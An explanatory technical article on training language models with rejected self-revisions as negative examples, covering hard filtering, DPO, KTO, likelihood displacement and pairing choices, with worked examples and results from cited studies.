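# Using rejected revisions as negative examples in language model training

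## How self-revisions are filtered, and what is thrown away

In self-revision, a language model generates part of its own training data by answering a prompt, criticising the answer and rewriting it to address the criticism. Some rewrites are no better than the original, so most pipelines filter them before training. The filter may be a preference model (a network that scores answers by how much a reader would like them), a verifier (a program that checks answers, for instance against the known solution to a maths problem) or a judge model (a language model that evaluates one answer or compares two). Rewrites that pass become training data, and developers usually delete the rest.

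The deleted text took as much compute to generate as the text that was kept, and the filter's rejection gives it a label. Researchers have several ways of training on it. Whether this helps depends on the filter, which makes mistakes. A method that uses rejections as well as acceptances might get more information from the same noisy labels, or it might train more of the filter's mistakes into the model.

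### One prompt through the pipeline

Training on a model's critiqued and revised answers goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers. In their worked example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's first answer, the draft, recommends a fictional app. The model then follows a fixed instruction to point out anything harmful or illegal in the draft, and writes a critique saying that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Finally, it follows a second instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and produces a revision that advises the user against hacking the wifi.

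The draft, the critique and both instructions are discarded before training. The original prompt and the revision are kept and joined like an ordinary exchange, so the model learns to give the revised answer straight away.

A filtered pipeline has one more stage, which accepts or rejects each revision. Suppose a preference model scores answers from 0 to 1 and gives the draft 0.15 and the revision 0.80 (these numbers are invented). If a revision must score higher than its draft, the filter accepts this one. If the model had instead written a revision that scolded the user and still named the app, that revision might have scored 0.12 and been rejected.

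Constitutional AI did not filter its revisions. Bai and colleagues gathered 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model. For each prompt they sampled four successive revisions, each guided by one of 16 written principles chosen at random. The paper's introduction mentions training on the "final revised responses", but its method section describes training on the revisions from every step, which would be about 731,000 of them. They used preference model scores only to measure progress. Average harmlessness rose with each round of revision, while helpfulness fell. They also noticed that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses.

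In the revision stage of Constitutional AI, the principles guided what the model wrote but were not used to discard any of it. Later accounts sometimes get this wrong. For example, the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists Constitutional AI among the generate-then-filter methods, with adherence to safety principles as the filter. A model did use principles to choose between answers in a separate, later stage, but it compared pairs of newly generated answers to train a preference model.

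In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured how much a filter adds on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with checkable answers, using a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B. With no training, the model solved 41.0% of puzzles on a single try. Training on 6,500 unfiltered self-revisions raised that to 52.9%, and training on 5,900 revisions that had passed a correctness check raised it to 63.0%. Even the unfiltered set beat no training by 12 points, so the results support a milder claim than the paper's conclusion that noisy revisions actively hurt. The filter added about ten points. Rewriting added about eight, since training on correct first attempts, with no revision, got the model to 55.2%.

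### Why a revision fails

A filter can reject a revision for three reasons:

- It is worse than the draft. The model "corrects" a step that was right, or cuts a caveat that the reader needed.
- It is no better than the draft, as when the model lightly rewords an answer that was fine already.
- It falls below a fixed standard, whatever the draft was like. A maths solution with a wrong final answer fails a correctness check even if it gets much further than the draft did.

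The reason a revision was rejected matters a good deal if the revision will be used as an example of a bad answer, though it hardly matters if the revision will be deleted. A revision rejected for failing to improve on a good draft may itself be a good answer, and one rejected for missing a fixed standard may still be the best answer the model has written to that prompt.

Real filters combine these criteria. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Meta had a model rewrite its own maths solutions more concisely. They kept a rewrite only if it was shorter than the original, ended naturally, met some structural requirements and reached the right answer. The filter therefore rejected a correct rewrite that was even one word longer than the original, just as it rejected incorrect ones, and this part of the training used none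 of the rejected rewrites.

### Training on what passes

Accepted revisions change the model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and it assigns each possible next token a probability given everything before it. The product of these probabilities along an answer $y$ is the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that the model gives that answer to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. SFT adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

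$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

averaged over a set of example answers. This pushes the probability of the examples up. Other answers lose probability only because the total has to stay at one, and the loss doesn't single out any particular answer to lose it.

Hard filtering, meaning training on accepted revisions only, is SFT with a switch. Write $\mu(y \mid x)$ for the distribution that revisions come from: the chance that drafting, critiquing and revising on prompt $x$ ends in the text $y$. Write $A$ for the verdict, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The loss is then

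$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,A \,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

Yin and colleagues write their objective this way, multiplying each revision's contribution to the sum by 1 if it was accepted and by 0 if it was rejected. They then divide the sum by the number of accepted tokens.

To see where this training leads, allow for a noisy filter and let $a(x,y)$ be the probability that it accepts $y$. On average $A$ can then give way to $a$, and the loss on a single prompt becomes $-\sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Let $Z(x) = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)$, which is the overall acceptance rate on that prompt. The loss equals $Z(x)$ times the cross-entropy between the distribution $\mu a / Z$ and the model's own distribution, and cross-entropy is smallest when the two distributions match. With enough data and a flexible enough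 model, training therefore approaches

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)}{Z(x)}.$$

The revisions start out in the same proportions as the model writes them. The filter then removes some, and the proportions of the rest are rescaled to sum to one.

Hard filtering doesn't rank the answers it accepts, so among answers accepted equally often, the model keeps the proportions it had when revising. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026), which presents another method that trains on verified self-revisions, similarly describes its ideal target as one that preserves the current model's relative preferences among correct answers. The two are close but not identical, because $\mu$ describes the model when it revises, not when it answers directly.

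If the filter lets a bad revision through (a false accept), the model learns to imitate it exactly as it imitates a good one.

The acceptance rate $Z(x)$ also determines how much weight each prompt has in training. If every prompt gets the same number of revisions, a prompt for which the filter accepts three quarters has three times the weight of one for which it accepts a quarter.

The loss contains no term for rejected revisions, so a mistake that the model made and the filter caught affects training no more than a text the model never wrote.

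### A thousand revisions

Suppose a model writes 1,000 revisions, of which 600 are good and 400 bad. The filter accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Bad | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

Hard filtering trains on the 560 accepted revisions. Of these, 80 (14%) are false accepts, so the filter raises the share of good revisions from 60% to 86% even though it is wrong one time in five.

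The rejected pile is less pure than the accepted one. Of its 440 revisions, 120 (27%) are false rejects, meaning good revisions that the filter rejected. The filter is equally accurate on good and bad revisions, so the difference arises only because there were more good revisions to misjudge. The share of false rejects in the pile grows as the model gets better at revising. If 900 of the 1,000 revisions had been good, the same filter would have rejected 260, and 180 of those (69%) would have been good. Anyone using rejections as examples of bad answers therefore needs a rough estimate of the share of all revisions that are good, as well as the filter's accuracy.

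### What the deletion costs

The 120 good revisions that the filter rejects are a fifth of all the good ones, but they are the easiest loss to make up. Another 250 revisions from the same model would add 120 good ones and 20 bad ones to those that pass. If the false rejects are random, replacing them takes only more computing time.

The filter can also remove whole prompts from the training set, which is worse. Suppose the model writes four revisions per prompt. On an easy prompt, where 90% of its revisions are good, the filter accepts 74% of them and rejects all four less than one time in 200. On a hard prompt, where only 10% are good, it accepts 26% and rejects all four 30% of the time. Of the revisions it accepts on the hard prompt, 69% are bad. The training set therefore shifts towards what the model could already do, and its labels are least reliable on the prompts where the model has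 most to learn.

The Countdown experiment gives a real case. He and colleagues sampled 16 first attempts on each of 8,000 questions and kept correct ones. The model got at least one right on 78.7% of the questions. The remaining fifth, presumably the hardest, supplied no training example at all. (These were drafts rather than revisions, but the arithmetic of filtering is the same.)

The filter also caught 320 bad revisions. Each is a specific mistake that this model makes when trying to improve an answer, and SFT on the accepted revisions cannot teach the model about it. Some indirect evidence suggests that failures are worth keeping. In their main experiments, He and colleagues left incorrect drafts in the training examples, each followed by a statement that the draft was wrong and then by a correct revision. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 57.6% over eight maths and code benchmarks after training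 on 6,000 self-revision examples, some of which rephrased drafts that were already correct. The same model averaged 54.3% after ordinary filtered training on its correct answers, drawn from 15,000 questions, and 49.8% with neither kind of training. He and colleagues attribute the gain to the failed attempts left in the examples. That is plausible, though the two training sets also differ in other ways, and He and colleagues kept only failed drafts, discarding failed revisions as everyone else does.

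### Discarding where the data would allow more

Plain SFT discards rejected revisions because its loss cannot use them. Two recent designs had less reason to discard them, because both produced ranked answers.

Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Refine-n-Judge*, used a single language model as both reviser and judge. The model criticises an answer, refines it, and compares the new version with the previous one for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. If it prefers the new version, it refines that one next. The process stops at the first rejection or after ten refinements. They ran it on about 78,000 queries from TULU, a public instruction-tuning dataset, and most queries got only one or two refinements. The output for each query is a series of answers, each preferred to the one before, and any two adjacent answers form a preference pair (two answers to one prompt,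 one marked as better than the other). For fine-tuning, they used only the last answer in each series.

It worked reasonably well. They compared each model with a copy trained on the original TULU answers, on two chat benchmarks that use a GPT-4 model as the grader:

| Model | AlpacaEval, original | AlpacaEval, refined | MT-Bench, original | MT-Bench, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 79.3 | 84.8 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
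| Llama 3.3-70B | 88.2 | 90.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |

In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the smaller model trained on refined answers on 61.6% of queries and the larger one on 68.5%, according to the results table. The paper's introduction gives 70% and 75% without explaining the difference. Cayir and colleagues report no run that trained on every version of each answer, so their results don't show what the discarded versions would have added.

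They did check how steady the judge was, by repeating its comparisons ten times with the two answers in random order. When the choice was between the original answer and its first refinement, the judge agreed with its earlier verdict every time. Agreement slid to 80% within four refinements. Between the last accepted answer and the rejected one that ended the chain, it was close to 50%, which is a coin toss. I.e. the one refinement per chain that the judge formally rejected carries almost no information, and deleting it costs little. The comparisons low on the ladder are the ones the judge could reproduce, and fine-tuning on the top rung alone discards those too. (A judge can of course be steady and wrong.)

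The other design trains on preference pairs, each of which includes a losing answer. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) prompted a model to attempt each of 450 maths problems with eight different strategies, which gave 3,600 solutions. A judge model scored every solution from 0 to 1. The first model then had up to five rounds to repair each of the 1,247 solutions that scored below 0.4, and was told only that the solution was wrong or incomplete. Mohsin and colleagues kept a refinement only if its final score was higher than the original solution's.

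By their count, 1,095 of the 1,247 refinements (87.8%) reached a score of at least 0.6. Of the rest, 5.4% stagnated, 4.1% got worse and 2.7% ran out of rounds. The success rate is somewhat uncertain because the score at which repair stops is 0.6 in the main text but 0.4 in the appendix. They discarded the refinements that stagnated or got worse. In the training phase that uses refinements, only 691 of 2,680 pairs contain a refined solution, mostly as the winner over an unrefined one. The other 1,989 pairs contain two original solutions each.

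The method requires only that the two solutions in a pair use the same strategy and have different scores, so a refinement that got worse could have been paired with its original, with the original as the winner. Keeping these refinements would have added about 51 pairs (4.1% of 1,247), so Mohsin and colleagues lost very little by deleting them. With a filter like the one in the thousand-revision example, the same practice discards 44% of everything the model wrote.

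## Training on pairs with direct preference optimization

An accepted and a rejected revision for the same prompt can form a preference pair. The standard way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

### From a preference to a loss

DPO starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, called its reward, and that a reader prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

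$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. Answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and an answer three points ahead wins 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing.

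Before DPO, developers usually used preferences in two stages. They fitted a separate reward model to the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score highly on it. A penalty of strength $\beta$ kept the language model close to a reference model, which is a frozen copy of it from before training. The model that does best on this combined objective has a known formula:

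$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{C(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

In words, take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescale by $C(x)$ so that they sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log C(x).$$

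Nobody can compute $C(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. The language model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward model. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the model and its probability under the reference model:

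$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Writing $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l).$$

Each $\Delta$ measures, in nats, how much an answer's probability has changed since training began. An answer that loses one nat becomes about 2.7 times less likely. Both values start at zero because the model is initially identical to the reference model.

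The factor $\beta$ converts nats into points of reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, which most of the experiments below use, a change of ten nats gives one point. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change gives the same reward, so the model stays closer to where it started.

The margin, $m$, is the difference between the two scaled values. Its sigmoid is the probability of the filter's verdict under the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is large when the probability is small. At the start of training $m = 0$, so the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69.

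### What the rejected answer does

The gradient shows how each answer acts on the model:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Training steps go against the gradient, so they raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, a 2025 analysis of such losses, separates these effects of DPO into positive learning and negative learning, respectively. Both have weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. Supervised fine-tuning has only the positive component.

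The weight on each pair starts at half of $\beta$, falls to about 5% of $\beta$ once the pair reaches a margin of 3, and rises to about 95% if the margin is $-3$. Pairs that the model orders wrongly therefore affect training more than pairs it already orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

If the filter rejects a good revision by mistake, hard filtering only loses that revision. DPO trains the model to make it less likely, most strongly when the model still (rightly) favours it.

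### A falling loss and a less likely answer

The loss depends only on the margin, and very different changes to the model can produce the same margin. With $\beta = 0.1$:

| Change in preferred answer (nats) | Change in rejected answer (nats) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| +5 | −5 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| −2 | −12 | 1.0 | 0.31 |

In the last row, the preferred answer is about one-seventh as likely as it was before training. The rejected answer has fallen much further, so the margin is $0.1 \times (-2 + 12) = 1.0$ and the loss has improved by the same amount as in the other two trained cases. Since probabilities sum to one, the probability lost by both answers has gone to other answers, which the filter may never have assessed.

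This happens in practice. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named it likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls while the training loss also falls. The paper calls it benign if the probability shifts to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiment, models answered each prompt with a single token that agreed or disagreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved to harmless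 variants such as lowercase "yes".

The explanation is geometric. To choose the next token, a language model compares a vector for the current context (the hidden embedding) with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. A DPO step moves the context vector along the difference between the preferred token's vector and the rejected token's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, so the subtraction removes much of what they share, including much of what made "No" likely. The remaining direction can point towards tokens with unrelated or opposite meanings.

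For longer answers the hidden embeddings matter as well. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the positions of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define a similarity score, which they call CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity), as

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2,$$

and predict more displacement for pairs with higher scores. They tested this on three models by sorting a public preference dataset by score and running DPO on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more its preferred answers lost. In the lowest-scoring groups the preferred answers gained.

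### Why a draft and its revision make a risky pair

A revision often repeats most of its draft. Up to the first edit, the two are identical, so the log-probabilities of those tokens cancel out of the margin. The margin comes only from the edited tokens and whatever follows them.

Suppose the answers differ in one token, and the model gives the preferred token a probability of 0.5. That token can gain at most 0.69 nats, because its probability can't exceed one. A margin of 1.0 at $\beta = 0.1$ needs ten nats, so at least 9.3 must come from making the rejected token less likely. The words after the edit may be the same in both answers and have almost the same context, so lowering their probability in one answer tends to lower it in the other.

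Pal and colleagues, who proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive in 2024, suggested that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one answer into the other. Razin and colleagues also tested edit distance and found that it did not identify the pairs responsible. Neither of their datasets consists of drafts and light edits, though, so it is reasonable to infer that draft–revision pairs risk displacement, but their experiments don't directly settle this.

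Their refusal experiment is closer to self-revision, because the model wrote both answers itself. For training, they used 85% of a set of unsafe prompts, had a chat model answer each prompt twice, and used a judge model to label each answer as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to rank answers with the same label. The chat models were already fairly safe, so on more than 70% of prompts both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals. DPO then lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, even though compliance was never preferred to refusal in the training pairs.

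Razin and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding an SFT term for the preferred answer to the loss, as several other groups had proposed, prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the problem returned when they kept more. The better remedy in this experiment therefore required deleting at least 85% of the pairs, a considerable drawback for a method whose appeal is that it uses data that would otherwise be discarded.

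### Rejected revisions with no accepted partner

DPO also gets no training pairs from a prompt whose revisions all receive the same verdict, because each pair needs one accepted and one rejected revision. In the earlier example with four revisions per prompt, the filter rejects all four on 30% of hard prompts and accepts all four on 30% of easy ones.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, needs only a label of good or bad on each answer. It takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO compares each answer with the model's average drift from the reference model, instead of with a partner:

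$$z_0 = \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\lambda_y - v], \qquad v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \Delta(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\text{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\Delta(y)$ over answers that the current model would write. Generating those answers during training would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate $z_0$ by matching each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt. The multiplier $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for good answers and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones.

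A rejected revision lowers the loss when its probability falls relative to this average. Its gradient weight is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is greatest when $\Delta(y) = z_0$ and shrinks as $\Delta(y)$ moves away from $z_0$ in either direction. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer 30 nats from $z_0$ gets less than a fifth of the maximum weight. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to pairs where the model's ranking is furthest from the label. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO's lower weights far from $z_0$ protect it from mislabelled examples, but acknowledge that it can also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

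Both multipliers in KTO default to 1, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found it generally best for the good examples to have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With the 560 accepted and 440 rejected revisions of the earlier example, the defaults give a ratio of 1.27, which is within that range. On hard prompts where the filter accepts 26%, $\lambda_D$ would need to be roughly 3 to 4. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to bad examples for tasks such as preventing toxic output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains KTO by saying that a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, but the recommended settings don't do that.

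To test whether KTO depends on pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples before training Llama-7B and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate. The model still did better than one trained with DPO on the full set. In another test, on Mistral-7B, they kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. KTO's answers beat the dataset's reference answers 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO, but the margins of error (about 3.6 points each way) overlap.

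KTO treats a rejected answer as bad in itself, whereas a DPO pair records only that one answer is worse than another. KTO therefore suits a correctness check. *Step-KTO* (2025), for example, labels a maths solution by whether its final answer matches the known one. KTO suits a filter less well if the filter rejects revisions merely for failing to improve on a good draft.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, tried KTO on unpaired negatives from real conversations. People often tell a chatbot that it got something wrong, which labels the answer as negative but doesn't pair it with a better one. They used a language model to find such comments in a public collection of a million chats. It found 173,859 instances of feedback, about 15 negative for each positive. On chats that a person had also annotated, only 43% of the instances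 it found matched the annotations, although many of the others were debatable and it never confused praise with complaint.

They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 8,448 answers that users had praised. Then they continued with KTO, adding a sample of answers that users had said were wrong. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won against the original Mistral-7B, according to three judges (two reward models and GPT-4), with a further model that they fine-tuned on randomly chosen chats:

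| Judge | Random chats | Praised answers only | Followed by KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7b | 64 | 70 | 74 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 68 | 72 | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 75 | 78 | 79 |

The gain from KTO is one to four points, some of which may come from the extra round of training. The negatives did no visible harm despite the poor extraction, which is mildly encouraging for anyone with a noisy filter. Random chats account for most of the improvement in every row.

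### Pairs against accepted answers alone

Two experiments from 2024 compared training on pairs with training on accepted answers alone in a self-improvement loop, where a model generates its own training data over several rounds. Both started from 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The accepted and rejected answers in their pairs were first attempts, not revisions.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model judge its own answers to create preference pairs. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored each one out of 5 three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a pair unless they tied. After DPO on 3,964 such pairs, GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers on 49.2% of test prompts and the supervised baseline's on 14.5%, with ties on the rest. After a second round of DPO, on 6,942 pairs, these figures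 were 62.5% and 9.8%.

They also tried adding only top-scoring answers to the supervised data. With 11,254 of these, the model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%, so nearly three times as many examples produced no gain. Imitating these answers probably taught the model little because it could already write them. In the preference pairs, the low-scoring answers gave it a contrast to learn from.

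In Yuan and colleagues' own breakdown, the method did not improve mathematics or logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes the original method as performing poorly on mathematical reasoning. A model that can't reliably solve a problem is also likely to be unreliable at judging solutions to it.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, replaced the self-judge with a check against known answers. They sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school maths problems from a dataset called GSM8K, and paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't, ten pairs to a problem. They added the human-written solution to the winners, so that no problem went without one, and dropped problems with no wrong solutions. To the DPO loss they added an SFT term for the winner, divided by its length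 in tokens:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|},$$

with $\alpha = 1$. Test accuracy after one round was:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 63.5 |
| SFT on correct model solutions | 65.2 |
| The same, with twice the data | 66.9 |
| DPO on pairs | 61.8 |
| DPO on pairs, plus the SFT term | 73.1 |
| The same, with twice the data | 74.8 |

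Ordinary DPO did worse than discarding the wrong solutions. Starting it from a model already fine-tuned on the correct solutions didn't help (60.3%), so the SFT term has to be applied during preference training. The log-probability of the correct solutions rose over training with the term and fell without it.

Using the wrong solutions as negative examples helped more than generating extra answers and keeping only the correct ones. Doubling the number of correct solutions added 1.7 points, while using the wrong ones, with the SFT term, added 7.9. One reason may be that SFT on correct solutions also made the wrong ones more likely, by nearly as much, even though hard filtering had removed them from the training set. This is presumably because the two kinds share most of their text.

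Three further rounds raised accuracy to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%, so the gains had nearly stopped by the fourth round. The filter was also about as accurate as filters get. It could accept faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right number, but it would seldom reject a correct solution. The result therefore shows how much rejected answers help when their labels are mostly right.

### Constitutional AI on a small model

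In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) reproduced Constitutional AI using self-revision and DPO on Llama 3-8B, which is much smaller than the original model (about 52 billion parameters). Zhang first fine-tuned the model on 10,000 of its own final revisions, without filtering them. The fine-tuned model answered each harmful prompt twice, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful answer. Zhang then used DPO to train the model on about 5,000 of these pairs.

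The attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%. The average MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, with most of the loss on the second turn of each conversation. Some of the final model's answers ended in an endless loop of polite closing lines and smileys. Zhang traced this to the revisions in the supervised stage, many of which contained repeated emojis, and concluded that a small model needs cleaner revisions.

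That diagnosis is plausible, but the reported scores cover only the initial and final models, so they can't separate the effect of fine-tuning on revisions from that of DPO. The preference stage was also unlikely to fix the fault, because GPT-4o had instructions to choose the less harmful answer, and a string of smileys isn't harmful. If both answers in a pair ended in the same loop, choosing between them gave little training signal against it.

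Zhang later tried the proposed remedy in a project report for a Stanford course, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. GPT-4o-mini edited about 22,000 responses to remove loops, emojis and cut-off endings, under instructions to leave the meaning and any refusal unchanged. It edited the revisions before fine-tuning, and both answers in every pair before GPT-4o compared them. This method repairs flawed revisions rather than filtering them out.

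Training on the cleaned data was stable in this run. The DPO margin grew from 0.020 to 0.377, and the share of pairs in which the preferred answer had the higher reward rose from 32% to 68%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the final rewards imply that preferred answers gained about 4.7 nats of log-probability relative to the reference model, while rejected answers gained about 0.9.

The report calls the model collapse-free, but its only evidence is the training curves. Zhang notes that they resemble the healthy part of the curves from the earlier run, but that run ended with a model that looped. The project includes code to measure repetition, helpfulness and resistance to attack in the trained models, and running it is the next step.

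## Choosing what to pair a rejected revision with

DPO changes the probability of one answer relative to another, so a rejected revision's effect on training depends on the answer it is paired with. A developer with a draft and several revisions can pair them in three ways.

### Three pairs from one prompt

The model might have written both revisions in the earlier wifi example. The accepted revision advises against the hack, while the rejected one scolds the user but still names the app, as the draft did.

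| Winner | Loser | Scores | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted revision | Draft | 0.80 v 0.15 | always wins |
| Draft | Rejected revision | 0.15 v 0.12 | always loses |
| Accepted revision | Rejected sibling | 0.80 v 0.12 | is on both sides |

Training on the accepted revision as the preferred response and the draft as the rejected one teaches the model to leave out the app and give the better answer straight away. Both texts already exist, so nothing new has to be generated. But this pair doesn't use the rejected revision, and its preferred response is always a revision. Revisions may be longer than drafts, carry more caveats or contain phrases that reply to the critique, and DPO makes these features more likely along with the real improvement.

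If the draft is marked as preferred over the rejected revision, the failure enters training even on prompts where the filter accepted nothing. This pair requires no extra generation either. But both answers here name the app, so the pair mainly teaches the model not to scold people while recommending it, which is an odd lesson. The pair also discourages every habit the model has when rewriting, including useful ones. If the filter applies a fixed standard, the preference order can be wrong, since a revision that fails may still be better than the draft.

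If the accepted revision beats its rejected sibling, both answers are rewrites of the same draft under the same instructions. Extra length and leftover replies to the critique should be about equally common on both sides, unless the filter itself favours them. What remains is mostly the difference between a rewrite that worked and one that didn't. These pairs cost more, since the model has to revise each draft at least twice and the verdicts have to differ. On the hard prompts of the earlier example, where the filter accepts 26% of revisions, two revisions give a mixed verdict 38% of the time and four give one 70% of the time. (A sibling pair also depends on two verdicts, either of which can be wrong.)

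A developer could instead mix pairs where the revision is preferred with pairs where the draft is preferred, so that the effect of the rewriting style partly cancels out. In the thousand-revision example, the revision would be preferred in 560 pairs and the draft in 440, which is fairly balanced. A better reviser or a more lenient filter would make the mix much less balanced.

### How a small difference grows

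DPO can amplify a stylistic difference a great deal. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out which model minimises the DPO loss. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of winning answers to a prompt and $\pi_l$ the distribution of losing ones. If winners and losers are independent of each other, the minimum is at

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

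At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10. Before rescaling, an answer twice as common among winners as among losers has its reference probability multiplied by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, while the probability of an answer equally common in both is unchanged. This is only a rough guide for self-revision, because a draft and its revision are not independent and training normally stops far short of the minimum.

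An experiment in Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, shows the amplification in practice. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer on average. Geng and colleagues then trained it on answers with two or three headings:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three beats two | 81.1 |
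| DPO, two beats three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three beats three | 6.1 |

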